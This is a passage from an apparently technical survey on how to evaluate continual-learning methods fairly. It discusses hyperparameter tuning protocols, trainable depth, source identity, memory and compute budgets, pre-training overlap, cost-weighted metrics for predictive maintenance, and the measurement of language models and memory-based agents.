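Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the constant λ in EWC. Researchers usually train a method on the whole sequence many times with different settings and report the best final result. A factory can't do this. It has to choose λ before training on the second camera's images, when the third camera may not exist yet, and it can't start again later without the first camera's images.

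Suppose methods P and S in the running example were two settings of one method, and the developer wanted the highest worst-source accuracy. After the second stage, P is ahead, with 80 against 74, but after the last stage S is ahead, with 72 against 66. A developer who had to choose after the second stage would pick P and end with 66, while a paper that reported the best setting in hindsight would report 72.

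Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, point out that many well-known studies even chose their settings on the test data. They propose a protocol with two phases:

1. In the tuning phase, the evaluator builds a practice sequence from one dataset, with the number of stages and classes expected in use. Each method trains with 30 random combinations of settings on five class orders, and the evaluator keeps the best combination.
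2. In the evaluation phase, the evaluator builds a sequence of the same shape from different data, trains each method with the chosen settings on five orders, and reports only these results.

They tested 15 class-incremental methods in more than 8,000 runs. Nine of the methods trained a network from random weights. The three newest of these, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, had reported slightly better results than DER, a 2021 method that adds a new feature network at each stage. With ten stages of ImageNet classes, FOSTER and MEMO came second and third behind DER on the average over stages in the tuning phase. On new classes, they came sixth and fifth of eight, behind the older methods WA, BiC and PODNet. BEEF has no result on the new classes because its training broke down for some seeds.

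The newer methods' fall looks smaller on final accuracy, where MEMO and FOSTER still ranked second and third on the new classes, at 61.9% and 61.5%, though far behind DER at 70.2%. DER led on both measures, but the newer methods dropped behind the older ones only on the average over stages.

The choice of tuning data had a much clearer effect on the other six methods, which started from a pre-trained network. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on the same 100 classes of ImageNet-R in ten stages. Only the data used to choose the settings differ.

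| Method | Tuned on other ImageNet-R classes | Tuned on photographs of birds |
|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| EASE | 78.3 | 63.4 |
| Adam-Adapter | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| L2P | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| DualPrompt | 70.0 | 68.3 |

EASE, the newest of the methods that classify by comparing features with class averages, fell from second place to last. The other five changed by less than two points. RanPAC's accuracy sometimes collapsed on particular orders. On ImageNet-A, photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, its final accuracy after 20 stages averaged 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points.

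Part of the newer methods' fall may come from the small search. FOSTER has 13 settings and plain replay has seven, so 30 random combinations cover much less of FOSTER's range. Cha and Cho chose settings by the harmonic mean of final accuracy and average accuracy across stages. By that measure, FOSTER's published settings scored slightly higher on the tuning data than those the search found (65.0 against 64.5), as did MEMO's (64.4 against 63.9). The experiments show how well a method works after a modest search, but they may underrate methods that benefit from careful tuning.

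They also cover only class-incremental learning. For domain-incremental data, an evaluator could choose all settings on the early part of a sequence. With deepfakes, for example, an evaluator could tune on the sets released before 2021 and score on the later ones. The tuning part should be as long as the data allow, because little forgetting builds up over a short sequence, which may favour settings that protect only weakly against it.

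*A continual learning survey* (2019) proposes an alternative that needs no practice sequence. At each stage, the developer finds the learning rate that works best on the new source alone, then starts with the strongest protection against forgetting and weakens it step by step until the model learns the new source well enough. This uses only data that the learner has. Cha and Cho object that it requires extra training and adds settings of its own, such as how much loss on the new source counts as too much.

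Whichever protocol an evaluator uses, the baselines need as many hyperparameter trials as the new method. A new method tuned over 200 trials will often beat an old one run with its published defaults, even if the two are equally good.

### How much of the network trains

A developer can train a whole network on each new source, or freeze most of it and train only the last layers. Papers usually make one choice for all their experiments. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied this choice while keeping everything else the same.

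The experiments used ResNet-18, an image network with eight residual blocks (groups of layers), and trained the last one, two, three or six blocks, or all eight. The five methods were online EWC (EWC with one running estimate of which weights matter), LwF, SI, GEM and DER. The five datasets were CIFAR-100, split into ten stages of ten classes, and MNIST, QMNIST, KMNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contain small greyscale images and were each split into five stages of two classes. Every combination ran on the same 11 orders.

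They had a theoretical reason to expect the rankings to change. Write L for the loss on the new data and Ω for the term that protects old knowledge. With some weights frozen, each step has the form

θ ← θ − η · P_S ∇(L + λΩ),

where P_S sets the gradient to zero for every frozen weight. Freezing therefore restricts both learning and protection to the same few weights, and methods with different terms Ω respond to this differently.

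To compare two rankings, Iordache and colleagues used Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Five methods make ten pairs, so without ties, each pair whose order is reversed lowers τ by 0.2. Here are the average final accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent.

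| Method | Last block | Last 2 | Last 3 | Last 6 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| LwF | 62 | 70 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| SI | 57 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Online EWC | 52 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 65 |
| GEM | 52 | 55 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

The lower three methods rank SI, EWC, GEM with two trainable blocks and GEM, EWC, SI with all eight, while DER and LwF are the top two in both settings. If DER is counted as ahead of LwF both times, three of the ten pairs are reversed and Kendall's τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

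Iordache and colleagues calculated τ for every pair of depths on each order and averaged it over the 11 orders. The mean ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST, where about a quarter of pairs were reversed, to 0.79 on KMNIST, where about one in ten were. The disagreement was greatest between training very little of the network and training all of it.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from chance. On Fashion MNIST with one trainable block, EWC, LwF and SI averaged 92%, 91% and 92%, with standard deviations of about three to four points across orders, and GEM and DER were one point apart. If the ranking within each of these two groups were random, two rankings at the same depth would disagree on about two pairs in ten, and τ would be about 0.6, which is not far above 0.49. Repeating the runs at each depth with different seeds would show how much the rankings disagree when depth doesn't change.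 The CIFAR-100 result is stronger evidence, because GEM's rise from 52% to 71% is many times larger than its standard deviation of about one point.

Training more of the network also tended to increase forgetting, but the size of the increase varied widely by method. On CIFAR-100, going from one trainable block to eight raised SI's average forgetting from 4 to 18 points, but online EWC's only from 2 to 3. On Fashion MNIST, LwF's forgetting rose from 10 to 21 points, and larger weight updates were associated with more forgetting.

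The study is limited to task-incremental experiments, in which the model knows which task each test image came from. Iordache and colleagues also used the same settings at every depth, such as an EWC penalty of 5,000, so some changes in the methods' ranking may occur only because a setting suits one depth better than another. They tested a single architecture with random starting weights, and the frozen blocks apparently kept those weights, whereas developers normally freeze layers that have already been trained. It is also unclear which method "DER" is, because they cite the expanding network that Cha and Cho tested but describe a method that replays a model's earlier outputs.

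The benefit of training more of the network can depend heavily on the starting weights. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, compared training only the final layer with training the whole network on landmark photographs. Full training was 23.7 points better when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but only 9.5 points better with a stronger network that had also been pretrained on a billion Instagram images. The starting weights can therefore determine whether a prompt method, which trains a tiny part of a network, beats full fine-tuning. An evaluator should state which parts train and compare methods at two or more training depths, retuning at each.

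### Whether the model knows the source

Methods that use separate parts of the model for each source depend on sending each test item to the right parts. Perfectly preserving one source's layers doesn't help if its test items are sent to another source's layers.

The DCASE baseline guesses which source a clip came from by running the clip through the network once with each source's normalisation layers. Each run gives a probability p_k for every sound class k. The system calculates the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, and keeps the answer from the run with the lowest entropy. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. The method works as long as each set of layers gives higher entropy on clips from other sources than on clips from its own. Casciotti and colleagues found that the baseline averaged 52.5% over the second and third sources when it had to guess,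 and 63.8% when they supplied the right layers.

An accuracy under guessing has two parts. If a share q of the items goes to the right parts, with accuracy a, and the rest goes to wrong ones, with accuracy b, the result is

q · a + (1 − q) · b.

On the third source, the baseline labelled 46.1% of clips correctly. Its accuracy with the right layers (a) was 56.9%, but only 16% of clips reached those layers (q), by Chang and colleagues' count. If those clips were as hard as the others, the wrong layers still labelled about 44% of their clips correctly, about 13 points less than the right layers. The loss could be much larger between sources that look less alike.

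In the contest, 20 of the 21 teams used some kind of separate parts for different sources, and Casciotti and colleagues name guessing the source of an input as a major bottleneck. Several of the best teams avoided picking a single set of layers. The third-placed team, for example, used several signals, including entropy and the distance to stored class averages, to estimate how likely each source was, and weighted the parts accordingly.

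Telling a model which source a test example comes from can reverse the ranking of two methods. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) collected results on Split MNIST, in which a model learns pairs of digits one after another. When the model was told which pair a test digit belonged to, GEM had the lowest accuracy of nine earlier methods, at 98.4%, and LwF scored 99.6%. When it was not told, GEM scored 92.2% and LwF 24.2%. Each pair has its own labels in this class-incremental version, so the effect is much larger than it would normally be if the pairs shared labels.

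*Structuring Relations Among Learning Paradigms via Protocol--Objective--Resource Reductions* (2026) argues formally that knowing the source can't make the problem harder, because a learner can ignore it. This result concerns the best that any learner could do, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular method improves when given the source. It does mean that a method given the source has an advantage over one without it, so the two don't belong in the same ranking.

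The way test items arrive also matters, because a system that sees a thousand clips from one source together could recognise the source from the batch even if no single clip identifies it. The DCASE rules prevent this by requiring a separate decision for each clip, without statistics about the test data, which is a fair test for a stream that mixes sources. In a factory where every image file records its camera, the source is known, so the relevant score is the one with the source supplied. Otherwise the main result should be the score when the system has to guess the source. The score with the source supplied and the share of correct guesses should appear next to it so that readers can see how much guessing lowers the score.

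### Memory and computing

Replay methods store old data, and those that store more usually do better. The 2020 GDumb study showed how much can depend on the stored data alone. GDumb keeps a fixed number of examples, divided as evenly as possible among the classes, and trains a new network from scratch on only those examples when it needs to classify something. With 500 stored images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 45.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for ER-MIR, the best earlier method in the same set-up.

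GDumb's rank changed with the conditions:

- On a task-incremental benchmark with 4,500 stored images, it scored 45.5% and iCaRL, a replay method that classifies by class averages, scored 48.6%. With 9,000 images, GDumb led by 57.3% to 49.9%. The two used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.
- On CIFAR-100 in 20 stages, its average over stages was 45.2%, far below the 63.8% of BiC. When the sequence began with 50 classes and then added one class at a time, GDumb scored 58.4% and BiC 47.1%.

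*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) argues that GDumb hardly counts as continual learning because it discards the old model at each stage. This is a good reason not to regard GDumb as a solution, but it is still a useful baseline. A method that does worse than GDumb with the same stored data has gained nothing from the rest of the training data. When sources share labels, the stored examples should be balanced across sources as well as classes.

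Counting stored images is a poor way to compare how much memory methods use, because images differ in size and some methods store other things, such as a copy of the old network, features or extra layers. Vahedifar and Zhang calculate that 20,000 ImageNet pictures take about 3,010 megabytes, while the same number of CIFAR images take about 61. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library with 19 continual-learning methods, therefore converts everything a method stores beyond its basic network into megabytes and compares methods at equal totals.

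On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 megabytes of memory to over 90% with 100, while WA reached only 82.3% with nearly as much. A memory of 100 megabytes would hold about 32,500 uncompressed CIFAR images, or nearly two thirds of the training set. With that much memory, iCaRL is close to joint training, so its high score is weak evidence of how well it performs without old data. Evaluators should therefore also report what share of the old data the memory could hold.

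For many companies, computing costs more than storing data. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing the whole CLEAR benchmark costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about 100 dollars. So they let every method keep all past data and gave each the same amount of computing per stage. Methods that need more computing per training step got fewer steps. Distillation, for example, got two thirds of the steps because it also runs the old model on every batch, which adds a third pass through a network to the usual two.

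No method beat plain replay with simple random sampling. On landmark photographs in order of upload, the average accuracy over 20 stages was 35.7% for plain replay and 26.4% for one common form of distillation. At the end, distillation trailed by 11.4 points with 40 steps per stage and by 3.9 points with 400, so more computation narrowed the gap but didn't close it. No method beat plain replay with 50 or 200 stages either. These results apply only where a developer may keep the old data.

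More recent studies have made equal budgets a more explicit part of the comparison, though they restrict memory as well. *CLIMB* (2026), a study of learning from unlabelled images, gives all its main competitors 2,500 stored images and the same number of backward passes, the step that computes gradients. It counts the passes as

views per image × training steps × batch size,

so a method can't gain an advantage by taking more steps or using larger batches. It lists one competitor, PCMC, only for reference, because that method used more computing and stored between 6,000 and 15,000 image patches.

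*Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) also keeps the number of trainable weights in each competing method within 5% of that in its own method, where the design allows. This prevents a method from scoring best just because it is larger. But a size that suits the new method may be wrong for an older one, so comparing them at several sizes would be fairer.

Another common budget limits training to one pass through the data, which can affect some methods much more than others. In the GDumb comparison, which allowed many passes, BiC finished ahead of iCaRL on CIFAR-100, 46.9% to 42.9%. In the single-pass experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues, iCaRL was ahead, 16.2% to 6.0%. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but one pass may not provide enough training to fit BiC's extra correction step.

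The evaluator should choose a budget that suits the intended use. A factory that can store every image but must update its model overnight should limit computing time, and a hospital that must delete patient images should allow no stored data. Without a particular use in mind, the evaluator can report accuracy at three or four budgets, including results for plain replay at every budget that allows stored data.

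### What the starting network already knows

In the same single-pass experiments, the best method that started from random weights reached 24.7% on CIFAR-100. L2P, which trains prompts for a frozen pre-trained network, reached 79.1%. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains of prompt methods may come more from the frozen network than from the prompts. Comparing prompt methods with a frozen baseline such as SimpleCIL, which needs only one pass through the training images, would test this.

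Simple classifiers do well in Cha and Cho's results too. Adam-Adapter (unrelated to the Adam optimiser) trains a small adapter at the start and then relies on class averages. With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, it scored 85.4% after 20 stages of bird species, compared with 67.9% for CODA-Prompt and 63.8% for L2P. A paper that compared only the two prompt methods would report a four-point improvement without showing that both were far behind a simpler approach.

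The same check is useful without pre-training. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) reports that fixed random features, computed directly from the pixels without any training, outperformed features that networks learned from the stream with single-pass methods.

A network's pre-training data may also overlap with the test data. In the clearest case, the test images themselves were in the pre-training data, so the network may have memorised their labels. More often, only the classes overlap. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, for example, both use ImageNet's classes, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet can already recognise the objects before the first stage. This raises its accuracy on every source and makes forgetting look less severe. It also favours methods that change the network little.

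The LibContinual results may show the effect of overlap with pre-training data. TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures in 200 classes. All 11 methods that started from random weights scored lower on it than on CIFAR-100, as expected with twice as many classes. But five of the nine methods with pre-trained networks scored higher on TinyImageNet, including SD-LoRA, which scored 88.7% against 82.8% on CIFAR-100. Overlap would explain this, although TinyImageNet's larger pictures may also suit these networks better.

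In ImageNet-C, each photograph appears in 15 corrupted versions, one per source. Unless the evaluator holds out the same photographs in every source, the model may train on a noisy version of a photograph and later be tested on the foggy version.

An evaluator can't always remove the overlap, since many pre-training collections are not public. Reporting the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved makes its effect visible:

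(A − A_frozen) / (A_joint − A_frozen).

In the running example, the frozen network averages 68.0 and the joint reference 90.3, so methods P and S, at 78.0, both achieved 45% of the possible improvement. Suppose another method starts from a network that scores 80 when frozen and 93 after joint training, and ends at 84. Its accuracy is six points higher, but it achieved only 31% of the possible improvement, and most of its lead came from the starting network. This percentage becomes unreliable when the frozen and joint scores are close together, so it should accompany the accuracies rather than replace them. If the pre-training classes are known, the evaluator can also report accuracy separately for classes that were and weren't in pre-training.

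### Conditions to report

| Condition | Example of its effect | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of settings | EASE fell from second to last of six when its settings came from bird photographs | The tuning data, the number of trials per method, and results on sources that played no part in tuning |
| Trainable depth | GEM rose from joint last to third of five on CIFAR-100 as more of the network trained | Which parts train, and results at two or more depths with new tuning at each |
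| Source identity at test time | GEM was 1 point behind LwF with the identity and 68 points ahead without it | Accuracy with and without the identity, and the share of correct guesses |
| Stored data | iCaRL beat GDumb with 4,500 stored images and lost to it with 9,000 | Megabytes stored, the share of old data this could hold, and plain replay with the same memory |
| Computing | Distillation ended 11.4 points behind plain replay with 40 steps per stage and 3.9 behind with 400 | Passes through the network per stage, including extra passes, at several budgets |
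| Starting network | The full-training lead over final-layer training shrank from 23.7 to 9.5 points with a stronger network | The pre-training data, the frozen network's accuracy, and known overlap with the test data |

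## Matching the measures to the use: maintenance costs, language models and agents

Two methods can compete under equal conditions and still suit different users, because users meet different data and lose different amounts when the model is wrong. Before choosing a summary of the accuracy matrix, an evaluator needs to answer four questions:

- Which sources will still supply data once the model is in use?
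- What share of the data will each one supply, and will the shares change?
- What does an error on each source cost, and do some kinds of error cost more than others?
- Can the user tolerate one source on which the model does badly?

An average across sources should weight each source by its expected share of use, with a weight of zero for any source that has gone out of use. Whether accuracy is the right measure to average depends on the costs. If the model must not fail on any source, each source also needs its own limit, because the average can be high even when the model fails on one of them.

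The correct answers for an old source can also change. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding defects in images of industrial products, lists changing quality standards among the conditions it doesn't test. If a factory tightens its standard, some parts that used to pass should now fail. A model that has learned the new standard will lose accuracy on the old test set, and the matrix will show forgetting where none occurred. The factory has to relabel the old test items before it can use that test set's column.

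### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to schedule service before a machine breaks down. At Bosch, the engineering company, new product configurations keep entering production while older ones remain in operation. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies this case of domain-incremental learning with 25 configurations over five years.

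In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, an earlier study that also used Bosch data, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) say that keeping all the old data was not an option because of its volume, governance rules and system constraints. Their method reconstructs old training examples from the weights of the trained network and mixes them with the new data.

Feuerriegel compared continual-learning methods with four kinds of baseline: naive fine-tuning, domain adaptation (adjusting a model to a new input distribution), online learning (updating the model as data arrive) and a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better than the baselines and had cost-related indicators more than 40% lower.

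To turn predictions into costs, an evaluator needs two prices: the cost of a breakdown, c_f, and the cost of a planned replacement, c_r. If a replacement always prevents the breakdown, the total is

cost = c_f × (missed failures) + c_r × (replacements, including false alarms).

Replacing a part is worthwhile when the predicted probability of failure is above c_r/c_f, the cost of a replacement divided by the cost of a breakdown. If a replacement costs €1,000 and a breakdown €10,000, the threshold is 10%.

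Feuerriegel also used robust optimisation, which in general means choosing the action whose worst outcome over a range of plausible values is least bad. Suppose the model puts the probability of failure at 8%, but anything from 5% to 20% is plausible. At 8%, waiting has an expected cost of €800, so a manager who trusted the estimate would wait. The robust choice is to replace the part, because waiting would cost €2,000 on average if the true probability were 20%.

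In the Bosch study, continual learning did better than the baselines on both accuracy and cost. The ranking of two individual methods can still differ between the two measures. In this invented example, two models check 1,000 machines, of which 50 are about to fail.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 60 | 0 |
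| Replacements | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Cost | €330,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 |

Model 2 costs 39% less than model 1, although it makes more mistakes and is less accurate than a program that does nothing. It is cheaper than model 1 whenever a breakdown costs more than 3.5 times as much as a replacement. Accuracy ranks methods in the same order as cost only if a breakdown costs exactly twice as much as a replacement, because a missed failure then adds the same cost as a false alarm.

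The percentage saved also depends on the prices. With a ratio of 20 instead of 10, model 2 would cost 52% less than model 1. *Branching out* (2026), a study of replacement policies for machines with several parts, found the same pattern. The cost of every policy rose linearly with the cost of a failure, but more slowly for the new policies. The best of these saved up to 35% when a failure cost 8 times as much as a replacement, and up to 65% in tests where the ratio reached 11.7. A factory where breakdowns are cheap may therefore save less than the 40% that Bosch saved.

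The four baselines also test different things. Separate models for each configuration can't forget, so beating them suggests that data from other configurations helped. Part of the saving may come from the robust optimisation, unless the baselines used it too. Running a baseline with and without that step would show how much it saves.

### A rule with traffic weights and a limit

A developer who knows the future data mix can combine the four answers in one rule. Among the methods that lose no more than d points on any source still in use, the rule picks the one with the highest expected accuracy:

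maximise Σⱼ λⱼ R(T,j), subject to R(j,j) − R(T,j) ≤ d for every source with λⱼ > 0,

where λⱼ is the share of the data that source j will supply. This is the same weighting that turns the per-source average into pooled accuracy, except that the weights come from the expected traffic instead of the test sets.

Suppose the factory in the running example allows a loss of at most 15 points. In the first mix of images, cameras A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20%. In the second, the factory has retired camera A, and B and C supply 40% and 60%.

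| | Method P | Method S |
|---|---|---|
| First mix: largest loss on a source in use | 24 points (fails) | 2 points (passes) |
| First mix: expected accuracy | 74.4 | 80.6 |
| Second mix: largest loss on a source in use | 10 points (passes) | 0 points (passes) |
| Second mix: expected accuracy | 85.2 | 72.8 |

The factory should choose S for the first mix and P for the second. S and P have the same per-source average, 78.0, so that average would not have helped with either decision.

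The limit matters most for a source with little traffic. If camera A still supplied 5% of the images, B 35% and C 60%, P's expected accuracy would be 84.6 and S's 73.5, but P would fail the limit because it lost 24 points on A. Choosing S instead would lower expected accuracy by 11 points. Since the factory knows which camera took each image, it could use the model saved after the first stage, which scores 90 on A, for camera A's images and P's final model for the rest.

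A limit on losses has the same weakness as every forgetting measure, because S passes it on C without having learned C well. A minimum accuracy avoids this. With a minimum of 70, P fails on A and S passes everywhere. With a minimum of 75, S fails on B and C, and neither method is good enough for the first mix.

If the developer can put a price on errors, the average can include it. The expected cost per image is Σⱼ λⱼ cⱼ (1 − R(T,j)), where accuracies are fractions and cⱼ is the cost of an error on source j. If A is 5% of the traffic and errors on B and C cost one unit each, S becomes cheaper than P once an error on A costs more than about 11 units. A limit is more useful when nobody can put a price on errors, for instance because they break a contract or harm people.

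*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) also argues that a comparison of ways to maintain an AI system should first check which options meet the same acceptance requirements, then compare their costs. Its cost formula covers the initial set-up and, for each period, staff time, training compute, fixed operating costs, the cost of serving the workload and the cost of failures. Annotation or retraining costs may cancel out what a method saves by reducing errors.

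Traffic can also shift while the model is learning. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives each family of tasks a weight at every point in the stream and averages performance over the whole stream. A partly forgotten family keeps lowering this average until the system relearns it. The usual average over stages is the special case in which all sources seen so far have equal traffic.

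### Language models and mixed units

Averaging is harder for language models because their sources are often scored in different ways. TRACE, a 2023 benchmark by Xiao Wang, Yuansen Zhang and colleagues, trains a model on eight tasks in turn, including classifying central-bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Some tasks have right answers and are scored by accuracy. The summaries are scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference text, and the simplified news by another text score. Because the mean of the eight scores combines different measures, it has no unit.

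An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Accuracy and ROUGE-L are scored from 0 to 100. Bits per byte measures prediction error on running text as the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte, so lower is better.

| Source | Score | Starting model | Joint training | Method M | Method N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Accuracy | 50 | 80 | 77 | 71 |
| Meeting summaries | ROUGE-L | 30 | 40 | 33 | 38 |
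| Novels | Bits per byte | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The mean of the first two scores is 55.0 for M and 54.5 for N. If ROUGE-L were on a scale of 0 to 1, as in many papers, M's lead would grow from 0.5 points to 3.0, even though the models would be the same. The third score can't go into the mean because a lower value is better.

One remedy is to divide a method's improvement over the starting model on each source by the improvement from joint training, and then average these shares. This also works for error measures such as bits per byte, because both changes are then negative and the signs cancel. M's shares were 90%, 30% and 50%, a mean of 57%. N's were 70%, 80% and 75%, a mean of 75%, which puts it clearly ahead now. But if joint training had raised ROUGE-L by only one point, a random difference of half a point would change a method's share on that source by 50 percentage points.

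Bits per byte can be averaged over text sources because the unit is the same for all of them, and the weighted mean is the error on a stream that mixes the sources in those proportions. But a lower score is better, which can lead to sign mistakes. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) trained models on 15 text domains in turn, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare and Python source code. They kept the formula for backward transfer but applied it to bits per byte, so a positive value means forgetting, and they report getting the sign wrong themselves during the project. For forward transfer, they subtract the error of a bigram model, which predicts each byte from the one before it. The bigram error serves as a reference for each domain's difficulty.

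Their own architecture, CMP, learns without backpropagation. Its backward transfer was between 0.24 and 0.44 bits per byte, depending on the order of the domains. They report 15 to 19 times less forgetting than in a Transformer of the same size trained with online EWC, but the Transformer was still substantially more accurate. Someone choosing a model to predict text would prefer the Transformer, unless its final errors on the domains they care about were higher than CMP's.

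Text similarity can also miss what a user cares about. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a language model turns operators' requests into settings for computing resources. Settings of 3 servers and 30 servers differ by one character but have very different effects. The study therefore measures average performance and forgetting by the results of running the settings. The best settings also change with prices and workloads, even for identically worded requests, so old reference answers become outdated.

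### Abilities outside the training sequence

A per-source average covers only the sources in the sequence, but people who use a language model rely on abilities that none of the training stages targeted. TRACE therefore also tests general ability, instruction following and safety, and compares the results with those of the original model. After the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat was trained on TRACE's eight tasks, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.8% to 2%.

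Adding such a test to the average would hide most of the damage. If GSM8K were added to the eight tasks, its 26.8-point fall would lower the mean by only 3 points, and a gain of 3.4 points on each of the other eight would cancel it. A separate limit on the loss in each general ability works better, with a test before the first stage and after each later one. A company that only uses its model to summarise meetings can set a loose limit for mathematics but may still need a strict one for safety.

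The 2026 survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that repeated fine-tuning can still erode a model's general abilities and that developers lack reliable ways to undo the damage. Newer methods often leave the original weights unchanged. In *Little by Little* (2026), Lu, Zhao and colleagues freeze the parts they have already trained, add small new ones for each task and check whether the model keeps its pre-trained abilities.

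*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools. It compares a variant that favours learning with one that restricts changes to protect performance on earlier tasks, using four text tasks and four tasks that also use images.

| Tasks | Variant | Final average (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Plasticity | 76.10 | 0.40 |
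| Text | Stability | 70.65 | 0.27 |
| Text and images | Plasticity | 67.96 | 0.81 |
| Text and images | Stability | 68.92 | 0.22 |

The stability variant forgets less on both sets of tasks, but it is the better choice only for the tasks with images. The plasticity variant scored higher on all four text tasks, so it is the better choice there however traffic is divided among them. On the tasks with images, it scored 0.5 points higher on one and 1.0 to 2.1 points lower on the others, so it could come out ahead only if that one task supplied more than two thirds of the traffic. A developer who first checks whether one variant is better under any plausible division of traffic may not need to estimate that division precisely.

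### Agents that learn through memory

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a code editor. Many agents learn by saving notes, past attempts or reusable skills in a memory outside the model, while the weights stay fixed.

Such an agent can forget information that is still stored in its memory. The 2026 survey of agent memory explains that an old entry can become unreachable when newer entries rank above it in a search. It lists four conditions for a memory to count as retained: the entry still exists, the agent finds it, the agent uses it and the result improves. Checking only whether the agent can recall a fact does not test the last two conditions.

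An evaluator can measure learning, retention and generalisation in three steps:

1. Run the agent through the tasks with a growing memory, and again with the memory reset before every task. The difference in success is the gain from memory, which measures plasticity.
2. Freeze a copy of the final memory and repeat the earlier tasks. Any fall in success shows a loss of stability.
3. Use the same frozen memory on new tasks from outside the sequence and compare the results with those of an agent without memory. This measures generalisation.

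Freezing matters because an agent that saves what it learns during a test changes the thing under test.

How much the agent can gain depends on the tasks. For *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. They compared these with naive sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse. To compare memory designs, they developed MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

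The controlled sequences showed which memory designs learned better much more clearly than the naive sequences, which barely distinguished them. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. The controlled results are more useful to a developer whose agent will fix related bugs in one codebase. If the agent will face unrelated requests, the naive and held-out results are closer to its real work, and the memory design that did best on the controlled tasks may help little.

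*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also uses related tasks, in six areas such as database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. It divides the gain from memory into stability and plasticity. Stability here means the gain on the first task of each new variant, before the agent has received any feedback on that variant, so it is closer to forward transfer than to keeping old skills. Plasticity is the gain on later tasks of the same variant. An agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information.

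The benchmark also reports a normalised gain, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. If one agent rises from 40% to 60% and another from 80% to 90%, the first has the larger raw gain (20 points against 10) but the smaller normalised gain (33% against 50%). The second agent is still the better one to use. For this reason, AI Engineer (2026), summarising a conference talk on the benchmark, recommends comparing success, gain and cost side by side. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a proposed test for coding agents, instead combines plasticity and stability into a single score, which includes neither cost nor traffic.

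A gain from memory does not prove that the agent learned anything specific. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents received cards with lessons from earlier research tasks. On four energy-system tasks, cards that matched the task raised the score of an agent using a Claude Sonnet model by 14.7 points, and shuffled cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The benefit therefore didn't depend on getting the right lessons, which a comparison with only a no-memory agent would not have shown.

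The same study shows why the median should be reported along with the mean gain. On symbolic regression, where the agent looks for a formula that fits the data, the mean gain was 5.2 points but the median was −2.9. A few large successes produced the positive mean, and a typical user would have had worse results.

Memory that helps one kind of task can hurt another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on 12 rounds of code repair with recurring families of tasks. With everything else fixed, a useful skill could raise or lower overall performance depending on which families could retrieve it. The results therefore need a column for each family, as an accuracy matrix has one for each source.

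The best memory system also varied with the model in *SCLATE* (2026), which tested ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models over 30 simulated workdays. Every memory system beat having no memory, but adding a separate memory system to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

Cost can reverse the choice again. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) presents KEEL, which builds up and checks knowledge from earlier tasks. Compared with using no saved skills, KEEL raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved by 21.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80. The average cost of a solved task nearly tripled, and each additional solved task cost about $2.80. That is good value if a failed task takes an engineer an hour to fix, but poor value if the agent can try again for $0.19 with a fair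 chance of success.
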